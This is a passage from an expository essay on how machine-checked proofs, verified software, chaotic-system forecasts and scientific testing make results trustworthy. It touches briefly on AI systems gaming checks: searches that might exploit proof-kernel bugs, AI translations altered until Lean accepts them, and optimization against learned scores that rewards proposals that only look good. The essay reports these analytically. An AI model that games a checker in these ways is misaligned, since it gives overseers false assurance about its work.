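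The test probably makes models look worse than they would on a typical decision. Every question from a single run involves a direction that looked reasonable enough for an agent to try but then failed, and Pan and colleagues removed questions that all their judge models could answer from the wording of the options alone. The labels seem sound. Two people reviewed 100 questions, and once they had seen how the runs turned out, 98.8% of their clear judgments agreed with the recorded answer.

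Training on past outcomes helped where extra reasoning had not. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to reproduce the reasoning of a copy of itself that had been told which direction was better. On software tasks outside its training data, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then gave its choices as written advice to an untrained copy working on 41 of these tasks, and the share that copy completed rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. When all the advice was correct, the share was 39.0%. Some of the gain may have come from the warning that a decision was coming, because the advice described decision points found in earlier runs on the same tasks, which an agent starting an unfamiliar project would not have.

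## Machine-checked proofs and verified software

A computer can check immediately whether a step in a mathematical proof follows from what has already been established, whereas choosing a research direction is hard because the evidence comes only later. A proof assistant is a program that does this checking. Its user, a person or a language model, writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The examples here come from Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created, and from its library Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines of definitions and theorems.

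Most of a proof assistant can be unreliable without harm. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, describes how programs called tactics search for a proof and write it out in full detail. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks it. The check is the same whether the steps came from a careful mathematician, a buggy tactic or a lucky guess.

### What the kernel checks

Here is a complete Lean theorem with a three-line proof:

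```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) : p → r := by
  intro hp
  have hq : q := h1 hp
  exact h2 hq
```

The opening line states a theorem about any three statements p, q and r. If p implies q (assumption h1) and q implies r (assumption h2), then p implies r. For example, p could be "n is a multiple of 12", q "n is a multiple of 6" and r "n is a multiple of 3".

The proof first assumes p and names that assumption hp, which leaves r to be derived. The next line applies h1 to hp. This is valid only if h1 is an implication whose left side is exactly the statement hp establishes. Both are p, so the line yields a proof of q, named hq. The last line applies h2 to hq in the same way, which yields a proof of r, the goal.

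If the last line were "exact h2 hp", Lean would reject it, because h2 applies to a proof of q and hp is a proof of p. The conclusion would still be true, but that step wouldn't establish it. Lean would accept the original proof even if h1 were false, because the theorem only concerns what follows from h1 and h2. Anyone using the theorem to conclude r has to establish h1, h2 and p.

A long proof consists of many checks of this kind, and a working kernel is as reliable on the last as on the first. The author's error rate therefore affects how many attempts a proof takes, but not how reliable the finished proof is. If an author gets each step right half the time, independently on each attempt, a million-step proof takes about two million attempts with a kernel to reject the bad steps. Without a kernel, the chance of getting even 20 steps right is about one in a million. Voting works only if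 the right answer is the most common one, but a kernel can pick out one right answer in a thousand.

The kernel does not help much with finding the proof. A step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion, so the author still has to judge which steps are worth taking.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

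The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared it correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
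- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export, which contains no executable code, so nothing malicious in the source files could interfere.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the function Riemann studied. Michael Rubinstein checked all five of the code's main theorems and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they depend on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results). An independent kernel, nanoda, found no errors in any of them, he reports. An author who averaged one mistake per million declarations, with nobody checking, would have a 23% chance of getting them all right.

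Rubinstein also had Lean list the axioms that the theorems rely on. Lean lets an author skip a proof by writing "sorry", but the list shows any such gap as an extra axiom. Only Lean's three standard axioms appeared, which Sutherland (2026) names in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second provides a member of any collection known not to be empty, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once they have been grouped together. Mathematicians use all three routinely.

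On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. This version passed all of Rubinstein's checks, which included runs of six kernels.

Mathematicians could safely build on the theorem before any of them could fully explain why it is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright, relying on the Lean code for what is missing.

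### Checking the statement

A kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n of at least 3. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

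That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A version that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it proved the paper's main theorem.

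For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The statement also relies on definitions that many other people use. Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence against a careless error, which would probably have made the statement false, but weaker evidence against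 an error that made the statement easier to prove.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is meant to check. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may provide no support for the original, because the system can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. It finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A theorem is still proved if its formal statement is faithful and its formal proof is valid, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that the step has been checked.

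### Errors in the kernel

A kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. A single bug can undermine trust in every result the kernel checks, because a kernel that accepts one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, another proof checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain unusual definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression that the disproof placed there. Nanoda's developers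 had already fixed their bug, and Lean's had a fix ready an hour after someone reported theirs.

A program that searches for anything a kernel will accept is using the kernel's acceptance as a proxy for truth. A strong enough search might exploit a flaw in the kernel, much as Wang and colleagues' opponent exploited KataGo. So far this worry seems theoretical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. But AI has become very good at finding such bugs, and there was a short spike of them in Lean and other proof assistants in 2026.

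The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers. In the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether this is worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker can evidently help against someone looking for flaws, but it is less clear how often one has protected ordinary users.

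Another defence is to prove that the checker itself is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. But a mistake would now have to get past the original kernel in this particular proof and also leave con-leche with an exploitable flaw.

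The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a running program, or the supporting software it runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

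### Verified software

Programmers can use the same methods to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, a theorem about a program depends on assumptions about physical machines, networks and other programs, and these can be false.

A proof can still achieve a lot, as the verified compiler CompCert shows. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular type of processor, and an error in it can make a correct program give wrong results. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a search for such errors. The researchers built a tool that generates random programs in the language C, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was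 wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert was no exception, but its mistranslations came from outside the proof. Six were in its front end, the part that reads the source code, which nobody had verified. One made the compiler treat −1 as a large positive number in a comparison. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but real PowerPC chips have the limit. (Another program, the assembler, caught the resulting invalid instructions.)

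Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle end, which rearranges a program to make it faster, but found errors in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they couldn't find any mistranslations, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. The result doesn't cover text strings, fractional numbers or several other common features, because their random programs didn't use them. CompCert's main developer responded to bugs in the front end by extending the proof to cover more of it.

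Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, depend on more assumptions about the outside world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a set of rules, called a protocol, meant to keep the copies consistent even when messages arrive late or servers fail.

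| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row come from more than eight months of work that included a search for protocol bugs. Such protocols are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs recorded in mature, unverified systems.

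Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each client's request in one piece, but networks can split a request, and a partial one crashed the server. Chapar's developers assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. One of Verdi's crashes occurred inside a function generated from verified code. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not account for memory limits.

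Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to disable the safeguard against carrying out a request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the safeguard. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools were more serious for the method, since they could make the tools report that an incorrect program had passed.

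The table covers only three prototypes, so its proportions may not hold for other systems. But in both studies the faults were in the starting points of the long chain of reasoning, not in the reasoning itself. Such faults are easier to look for because the specifications, tools and connecting code that contained the 16 bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues aimed a testing kit at these parts and detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

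### Work without a checker

Few research decisions can be checked the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof. TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Given 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' choice on 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model was clearly worse than people and may have been little better than chance. An agent making five such choices in a row would match the experts on all five about 8% of the time at 60% accuracy, and 27% of the time at 77%.

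Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the others scored near it. The results give no sign that models got better at judging research during months when AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, though the margin of error is too large to conclude that they got worse.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Proof kernels suggest why such a gap would grow. A developer can have a model attempt a proof thousands of times, keep the attempts the kernel accepts, and train the next model on them, with little risk of rewarding a mistake. For a research proposal, the developer has only a learned score or a person's opinion, and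 optimizing harder against either eventually favours proposals that merely look good.

The best reply is that tasks a computer cannot check can become checkable. A computer could not have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis until people had written the necessary definitions in Lean, and CompCert's front end became verifiable once its developer had specified more of it. This works only as far as someone can write down what they want. IronFleet's missing safeguard illustrates the risk. When a program optimizes against an incomplete specification, nothing in the process makes it supply what the specification leaves out.

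Results can also take the place of a checker, as experiments do for scientific theories. Pan and colleagues got gains from training on past outcomes, which suggests that poor judgment on open-ended tasks can be improved. But they needed recorded runs in which one direction had visibly succeeded. For a safety proposal that nobody has carried out, developers can only train a model to agree with experts, which is a noisy target if people match the experts' choices just 77% of the time.

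## Planetary orbits and weather forecasts

In a formal proof, a valid rule stays valid however often the author applies it. A law of physics can be just as trustworthy and still give useless predictions after a while, because a prediction also needs a starting state, which nobody can measure exactly. Physicists know the laws that govern planets and moving air very well. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position tens of millions of years ahead, but meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next month.

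### The horizon of a chaotic system

A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a measurement of that state is off by ε₀, then after a time t the error is about

error = ε₀ × e^(t/T)

Here T is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Suppose a prediction is useful as long as its error stays below some tolerance. Setting the error equal to the tolerance and solving for t gives the horizon:

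horizon = T × ln(tolerance / ε₀)

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, so better measurements extend it slowly. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely adds T × ln 10, or about 2.3T, to the horizon, however long it already was. By contrast, when mistakes are independent and follow the p^n rule, cutting the error rate per step tenfold makes the chain ten times as long.

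The formula holds only while the error is small compared with how much the system normally varies. Beyond that, the prediction is no better than a guess based on typical behaviour. The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, and this assumption matters a great deal for weather forecasts.

### The inner planets

Until 1991, the only realistic calculation of the whole solar system's motion covered 44 centuries. Mercury moves so fast that a computer had to advance the planets about half a day at a time. In the 1980s the astronomer Jacques Laskar averaged out the planets' motion around their orbits and followed only the slow changes in the orbits. The resulting equations had 153,824 terms, but they allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer could cover 200 million years in a few hours. Laskar found that the inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) move chaotically,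 with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. A direct calculation over 100 million years confirmed that figure in 1992.

Laskar (2012) explains in *Is the Solar System stable?* that an error in a planet's position grows roughly tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Astronomers can therefore make precise predictions for a few tens of millions of years. To keep the error below the Earth's distance from the Sun for 200 million years, they would have to know the Earth's present position to within 1.5 billionths of a metre, and everything else that affects its orbit just as precisely.

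The chaos in planetary orbits enlarges an error by only about 0.02% over a thousand years, so it doesn't interfere with predicting eclipses or the planetary positions that spacecraft navigators need. A close flyby can magnify errors in a spacecraft's path much faster, but controllers can measure the path and correct it along the way.

### Statistics beyond the horizon

A single simulation that runs past 100 million years shows only one possible future, but a large set of simulations can show how often something happens. Laskar and Gastineau (2009), in *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth*, ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, all consistent with present knowledge of the solar system. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became highly elongated, and in many of those Mercury then hit Venus or the Sun.

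*Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts 16 collisions in that set: nine between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun. The collision rate is 0.64%, with a 98% confidence interval of 0.36% to 1.13%. The paper's own 10,560 runs, which used averaged equations like Laskar's, produced 42 collisions, or 0.40%. Another 2,750 runs, in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022), matched the earlier statistics despite using simpler physics. None of these simulations can predict Mercury's position a billion years from now, but they give roughly the same probability that its orbit will become unstable.

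The evidence on rarer events is weaker. In one of the 2,501 runs, the orbit of Mars stretched as well, and the whole inner solar system became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations on that case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus did in 18. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) found no such instability in 1,600 runs, and raises the possibility that the earlier disasters arose because the simulation failed to resolve close encounters properly. The 1,600 runs can't settle this, because if the true chance were one in 2,501, a set of that size would contain no case about half the time.

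These statistics also depend on having the law of gravity exactly right. Laskar reports that leaving out general relativity raises the chance of a collision within five billion years from about 1% to 60%. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, by 5.15 arcseconds per year under Newton's law alone and by 5.58, about 8% faster, with Einstein's correction. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Jupiter's orbit rotates by 4.25 arcseconds per year, and the closer Mercury's rate is to Jupiter's, the more easily Jupiter can stretch Mercury's orbit.

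A model that uses an exact law can still give wrong statistics if it leaves something out. Most simulations treat the solar system as isolated, but *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) estimates that about 19 stars pass within one parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years. Adding such stars to the simulations made Mercury's orbit 50–80% more likely to become unstable and gave Pluto, which was completely stable without them, about a 5% chance of instability. The effect depends mostly on the strongest encounter, whose strength varied more than a thousandfold from run to run. More precise measurements of the planets would not reduce this uncertainty.

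The Lyapunov time describes only the fastest-growing error, which partly explains why orbits with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years usually survive a thousand times as long. In *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023) calculated growth rates for the other errors and found that the slowest takes about 500 million years to grow by a factor of e. It corresponds to certain combinations of the orbits' properties that change very slowly, and there is strong evidence that these combinations limit how far the orbits can wander. The giant planets' orbits are steadier still: Kaib and Raymond cite a calculation in which, for an isolated solar system, the frequencies of the slow changes in these orbits drift by only about one part in 10,000 to 100,000 over five billion years. A single model of gravity can therefore predict some quantities much further ahead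 than others.

### Why better measurements may not extend weather forecasts indefinitely

If errors in a weather forecast double about once a day, the Lyapunov time is 1.4 days, and each tenfold improvement in the precision of atmospheric measurements would extend the forecast by 3.3 days, without limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that forecasts do have a limit, because errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones.

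The argument works roughly as follows. The atmosphere contains swirling motions of every size, from weather systems thousands of kilometres wide down to gusts. An error in swirls of one size spoils the prediction of swirls twice as large in about the time a swirl takes to turn over. In turbulence where the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) falls as k^(−5/3), this time is proportional to the swirl's size raised to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the turnover time by 0.63. If the largest swirls take five days, then measuring ever smaller ones gives a horizon of at most

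5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

The five days are only an illustration, but the sum is finite whatever number replaces them. That conclusion depends on how energy is distributed across swirls of different sizes. If energy fell as k^(−3), swirls of every size would take equally long to turn over, each halving would add another five days, and the forecast horizon would have no limit. The real atmosphere follows this steep law at large sizes and the shallow one below about 400 kilometres.

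Simulations based on the physical equations support a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran the German weather model ICON on a grid fine enough to represent individual storm clouds. The runs started with differences a thousandth the size of today's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. Within 12 hours, the variance of the wind across the runs had grown about 100,000-fold, mainly where it was raining. Growth then slowed, with the variance doubling about once a day as the differences spread to larger scales.

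Selz and Craig varied the size of the starting errors in a coarser version of ICON. Reducing them to a tenth of today's level lengthened the forecast about as much as the logarithmic formula predicts. Further reductions helped progressively less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Meteorologists in this debate use "the butterfly effect" to mean this rapid growth of tiny errors and the limit it creates.

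The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite recent work arguing that Lorenz's 1969 model left out too many processes to give a numerical estimate of the limit. The table combines the estimates they list with Selz and Craig's result.

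| Method | Estimated limit |
| --- | --- |
| ICON with starting errors down to a thousandth of today's | 12–13 days |
| Forecasts for the middle latitudes with starting errors a tenth of today's | About 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of models that represent storm clouds | 17 days in the middle latitudes, more than 20 in the tropics |
| Average of many forecasts | About 23 days |

These figures use different definitions of a useful forecast. ICON's limit, for example, is the time at which the spread among runs reaches a quarter of its maximum, and a higher threshold would give a longer limit. The average of many forecasts stays useful longer partly because random errors cancel, but it can't describe an individual storm.

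### Ensemble forecasts

Meteorologists can estimate how much the starting error will matter on a given day, even though they can't remove it. They do this with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states, all plausible given the measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50. It generates the starting states partly by adding small random changes to the observations and to the model that helps interpret them. Many ensembles also vary the approximations used for processes too small for the model's grid. If it rains in Paris on Saturday in 35 of 50 forecasts, the estimated chance of rain is 70%.

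The spread also gives each forecast its own horizon. The members may still agree after eight days in one forecast and scatter after three in another. Selz and Craig mention that heavy thunderstorms over continents and tropical cyclones that move into the middle latitudes can make forecasts unusually unreliable. A forecaster who knew only the average horizon would trust forecasts in those situations too much.

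An ensemble's probabilities still have to be calibrated, which requires the typical spread of its forecasts to match the typical error of their average. Making small changes to the starting state doesn't guarantee that match. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of three ways to build an ensemble from Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model that learned from past weather. All three underestimated the uncertainty. Ensemble members that share one model share its faults, as reward models trained on similar data share faults with each other.

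### Forecasting models that learned from past weather

Pangu-Weather is a learned simulator without actions. Developers typically train such models on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then feed the output back in to forecast further. These models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than models that solve the physical equations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also beat the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures.

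Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather also reproduces the growth of errors. With starting differences as large as today's errors, it broadly agreed with a physics-based model. With differences a thousandth as large, it completely missed the rapid early growth. Taken at face value, its behaviour would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Selz and Craig regard this as a fault in the model, not evidence about the atmosphere.

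Selz and Craig's 2026 study repeated the test with six learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Some showed fast early error growth, but it was unrelated to rainfall and came from numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when the models ran on CPUs instead of GPUs. All the runs started from the same day in June 2021, so the study covers only one weather situation.

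Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that getting the growth of errors wrong is a major reason these weather models forecast so well. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale circulation, and 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale motion. Networks trained on coarse data, with only the slow variables and long time steps, predicted those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed something close to it, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large.

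Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in a network trained on coarse data than in the full system. The proposed explanation is that the network learns the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them, so errors in the fast variables can't spread to the slow ones. Here the less complete model has a longer horizon, at least for the large-scale patterns that most forecasts concern.

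Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to one, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, but the period of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the simplified atmosphere, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and ordinary compounding error could explain much of the loss.

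Selz and Craig offer a different explanation for the missing butterfly effect. The records used for training contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in their test, so a model cannot learn from them how such differences grow. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same failure in networks trained on simulated data, which has no measurement errors. This suggests that coarse data is enough to cause the failure, though measurement errors could still contribute.

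### Forecasts adjusted with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a learned model developed by Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They produced forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they calculated how changes to the starting state would affect the forecast's error over the next 14 days, compared with what actually happened. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce that error and repeated the process many times.

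After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error than ordinary ones on average, and all 732 improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment period to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5. They stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions, and showed detectable skill until day 33.

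This shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month. Vonich and Hakim argue that no such states should exist if small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. They suggest that these errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models may not be a defect.

The problem with this argument is that the adjustments were calculated using the next month's weather, which GraphCast was supposed to predict. With that information, an optimizer can find a starting state that compensates for GraphCast's own errors, and perhaps for small-scale disturbances that no measurement could have revealed. To test this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting states. Four days ahead, the adjustments reduced squared error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather,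 and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. The adjustments evidently corrected both errors in the starting state and faults specific to GraphCast. The 21% may understate the improvement in the starting state, because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data.

Vonich and Hakim also consider whether the adjustments work like adversarial attacks, which exploit quirks of a neural network. They think this is unlikely, partly because their method reduces error, whereas attacks increase it. That is a weak reason, since an optimizer can exploit quirks to reduce error too. The average adjustment is better evidence because it makes physical sense. It strengthens the tropical circulation, which other observations suggest the original data underestimate. But applying the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from changes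 tailored to each forecast.

Another obstacle is that the starting state must be far more precise than any weather instrument can measure. Differences between GraphCast runs double about once a day, so a change to the starting state could in principle grow about a billionfold in 30 days. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted starting states over windows longer than 14 days, the changes needed were too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and they had to switch to 64-bit numbers. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in real time, as a forecaster would have to.

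Their result is therefore compatible with a limit of about two weeks on forecasts made from measurements. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that small-scale disturbances quickly overwhelm everything larger, unless hindsight can compensate for a month of them. Selz and Craig still trust physics-based models more on this question, because the learned models disagree with each other and behave in physically inconsistent ways. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreeing with a physics-based simulation does not by itself make a learned model wrong. Forecast records can't settle the dispute yet, because the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only after errors in the starting conditions had fallen to about a tenth of their present size.

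### Where learned forecasts can be trusted now

The missing butterfly effect does not seem to harm everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are large enough to hide it. Developers train newer learned models to generate ensembles with a realistic spread. Chen and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days. For patterns about 4,000 kilometres across or larger, the spread in all four was close to ECMWF's after about 12 hours and grew at the same rate from then on.

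The results were less consistent at smaller scales. At about 400 kilometres, three of the models had a realistic spread from the start. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's spread and never reached it. The comparison covers a single starting date and compares one set of forecasts with another, so it can't show how often either is right.

Extreme weather is a more immediate weakness. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which learned models failed to predict extremes unlike anything in their training data, and another in which physics-based models did better than learned ones on record-breaking events. Physical laws still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a learned model has to extrapolate. Some learned models can generalize from similar events in other regions, as may have happened with Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, but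 this works only if a similar event has occurred somewhere.

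## How scientific testing produces models that can be built on

Applying a physical law to a storm stronger than any on record is also an extrapolation, and it can fail even though the law has been tested for centuries. Nineteenth-century astronomers twice used the same reasoning from Newton's law of gravity to infer an unseen planet. The first inference led to the discovery of Neptune, but the second planet does not exist.

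### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was more than an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) away from its calculated position. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, then worked out where that planet had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at the predicted place and found Neptune within one degree of it.

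In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury, whose orbit was rotating faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Two observers reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without a new planet.

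General relativity also explains why the first inference was safe. According to Einstein's theory, an orbit rotates by an extra

6πGM / (c² × a × (1 − e²))

radians per revolution, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. That comes to 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury and 0.0024 for Uranus. Newton's law was therefore wrong for Uranus too, but by far too little to explain a discrepancy of more than an arcminute.

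Astronomers before Einstein could not have made this comparison, because the speed of light plays no part in Newton's theory. They knew that Mercury, the fastest planet and the closest to the Sun, was at the edge of the range in which they had tested the law, but they could not tell from the theory that it would fail there first. They also had reason from experience to suspect an unseen planet before a flaw in the law. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut had proposed changing Newton's law because the Moon's orbit rotated about twice as fast as calculated, then discovered that the calculation was wrong.

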